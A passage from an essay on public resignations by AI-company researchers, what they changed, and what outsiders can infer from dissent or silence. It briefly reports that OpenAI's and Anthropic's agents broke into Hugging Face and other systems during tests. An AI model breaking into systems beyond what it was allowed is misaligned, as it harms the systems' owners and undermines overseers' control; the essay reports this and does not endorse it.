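Of the public resignations, Coxon's is the most likely to have changed something. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's post. The heads of several AI companies then called for a slowdown.

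But the companies had started to slow down before Coxon resigned. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and about a week later Anthropic announced break-ins by its own models. Both paused some of their tests. More than 1,000 employees signed the letter about pacing on 28 July, and OpenAI announced its training slowdown on 18 August, three weeks before Coxon's post. The break-ins would have given chief executives a reason to call for a slowdown in September even if Coxon had stayed.

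The post probably did more for public attention, which surged only after it appeared, although the break-ins had been public for weeks. Hiscott and Hendrycks think the executives' calls also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the surge was due to Coxon alone.

His clearest effect was on other insiders. His post prompted Benton to write that week, and Hubinger and Marks were both responding to it. If researchers keep quiet partly because everyone else does, like the safety team whose ten members all hide the same doubt, one person who speaks up can show the rest that their doubts are common.

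The departures and dismissals did not stop the companies from building stronger models. Nolan reported that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. The training had started on 28 August, ten days after OpenAI announced its slowdown.

The record also makes leaving look more effective than staying, because outsiders can see resignations but little of what happens inside. If a memo persuades a company to delay a launch or drop a misleading sentence, the public may never hear that there was a problem. The same is true of a memo that everyone ignores, unless its writer resigns and talks about it.

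### What outsiders can infer

People who resign in public are more worried or angrier than most staff, or better able to afford it. At least a third of the whistleblowers in the 30-case study seemed to have a grudge, although at least 87% also had moral reasons. Giving up money is good evidence that someone is sincere, but it doesn't show that they are right, and we can learn little from it about colleagues who stayed.

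Outsiders can learn even less from an employee's silence. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and half of them doubt its official position. Say 25 of the doubters criticise the company publicly, and so do 5 of the others, perhaps because of a quarrel with a manager. An outsider who hears one of these 30 critics can be about 83% confident that the person really doubts the position. Of the 970 who say nothing, 475 also doubt it, which is 49%, barely lower than the 50% among all employees.

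Now suppose the company dismisses a few critics, and the number of doubters who speak publicly falls from 25 to 5. Newspapers would carry far less criticism, but just as many employees would have doubts. A fall in public dissent after a dismissal is therefore poor evidence that staff now agree with the company.

Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Nolan notes that before Coxon, most public criticism of this kind was of OpenAI, and Anthropic had largely escaped it. That may be because Anthropic treated safety better, but its staff may also have felt more loyal or been more convinced that they had to win the race. Hubinger's and Marks's posts show that a company with few public defectors can still have many worried employees.

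Insiders' warnings are also weaker evidence of AI's danger than they seem, because the basic worry is common among people outside AI companies. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no link to a company. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Hubinger's estimate is more urgent, since it covers the next decade and the survey figure has no deadline.

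Insiders can add knowledge of how their companies work, but many have shared little of it. In *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Platformer complained in 2024 that the people behind the right-to-warn letter accused companies of recklessness but offered few details. Confidentiality agreements partly explain the lack of detail. Coxon's post has the same weakness, since almost nothing in it would help a regulator decide what to inspect.

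Robinson gave outsiders more useful information, apparently without revealing any secrets. In three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson wrote, "I never encountered a colleague" with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

A reporter or regulator could ask OpenAI how many such people it employs, and the answer wouldn't depend on anyone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.
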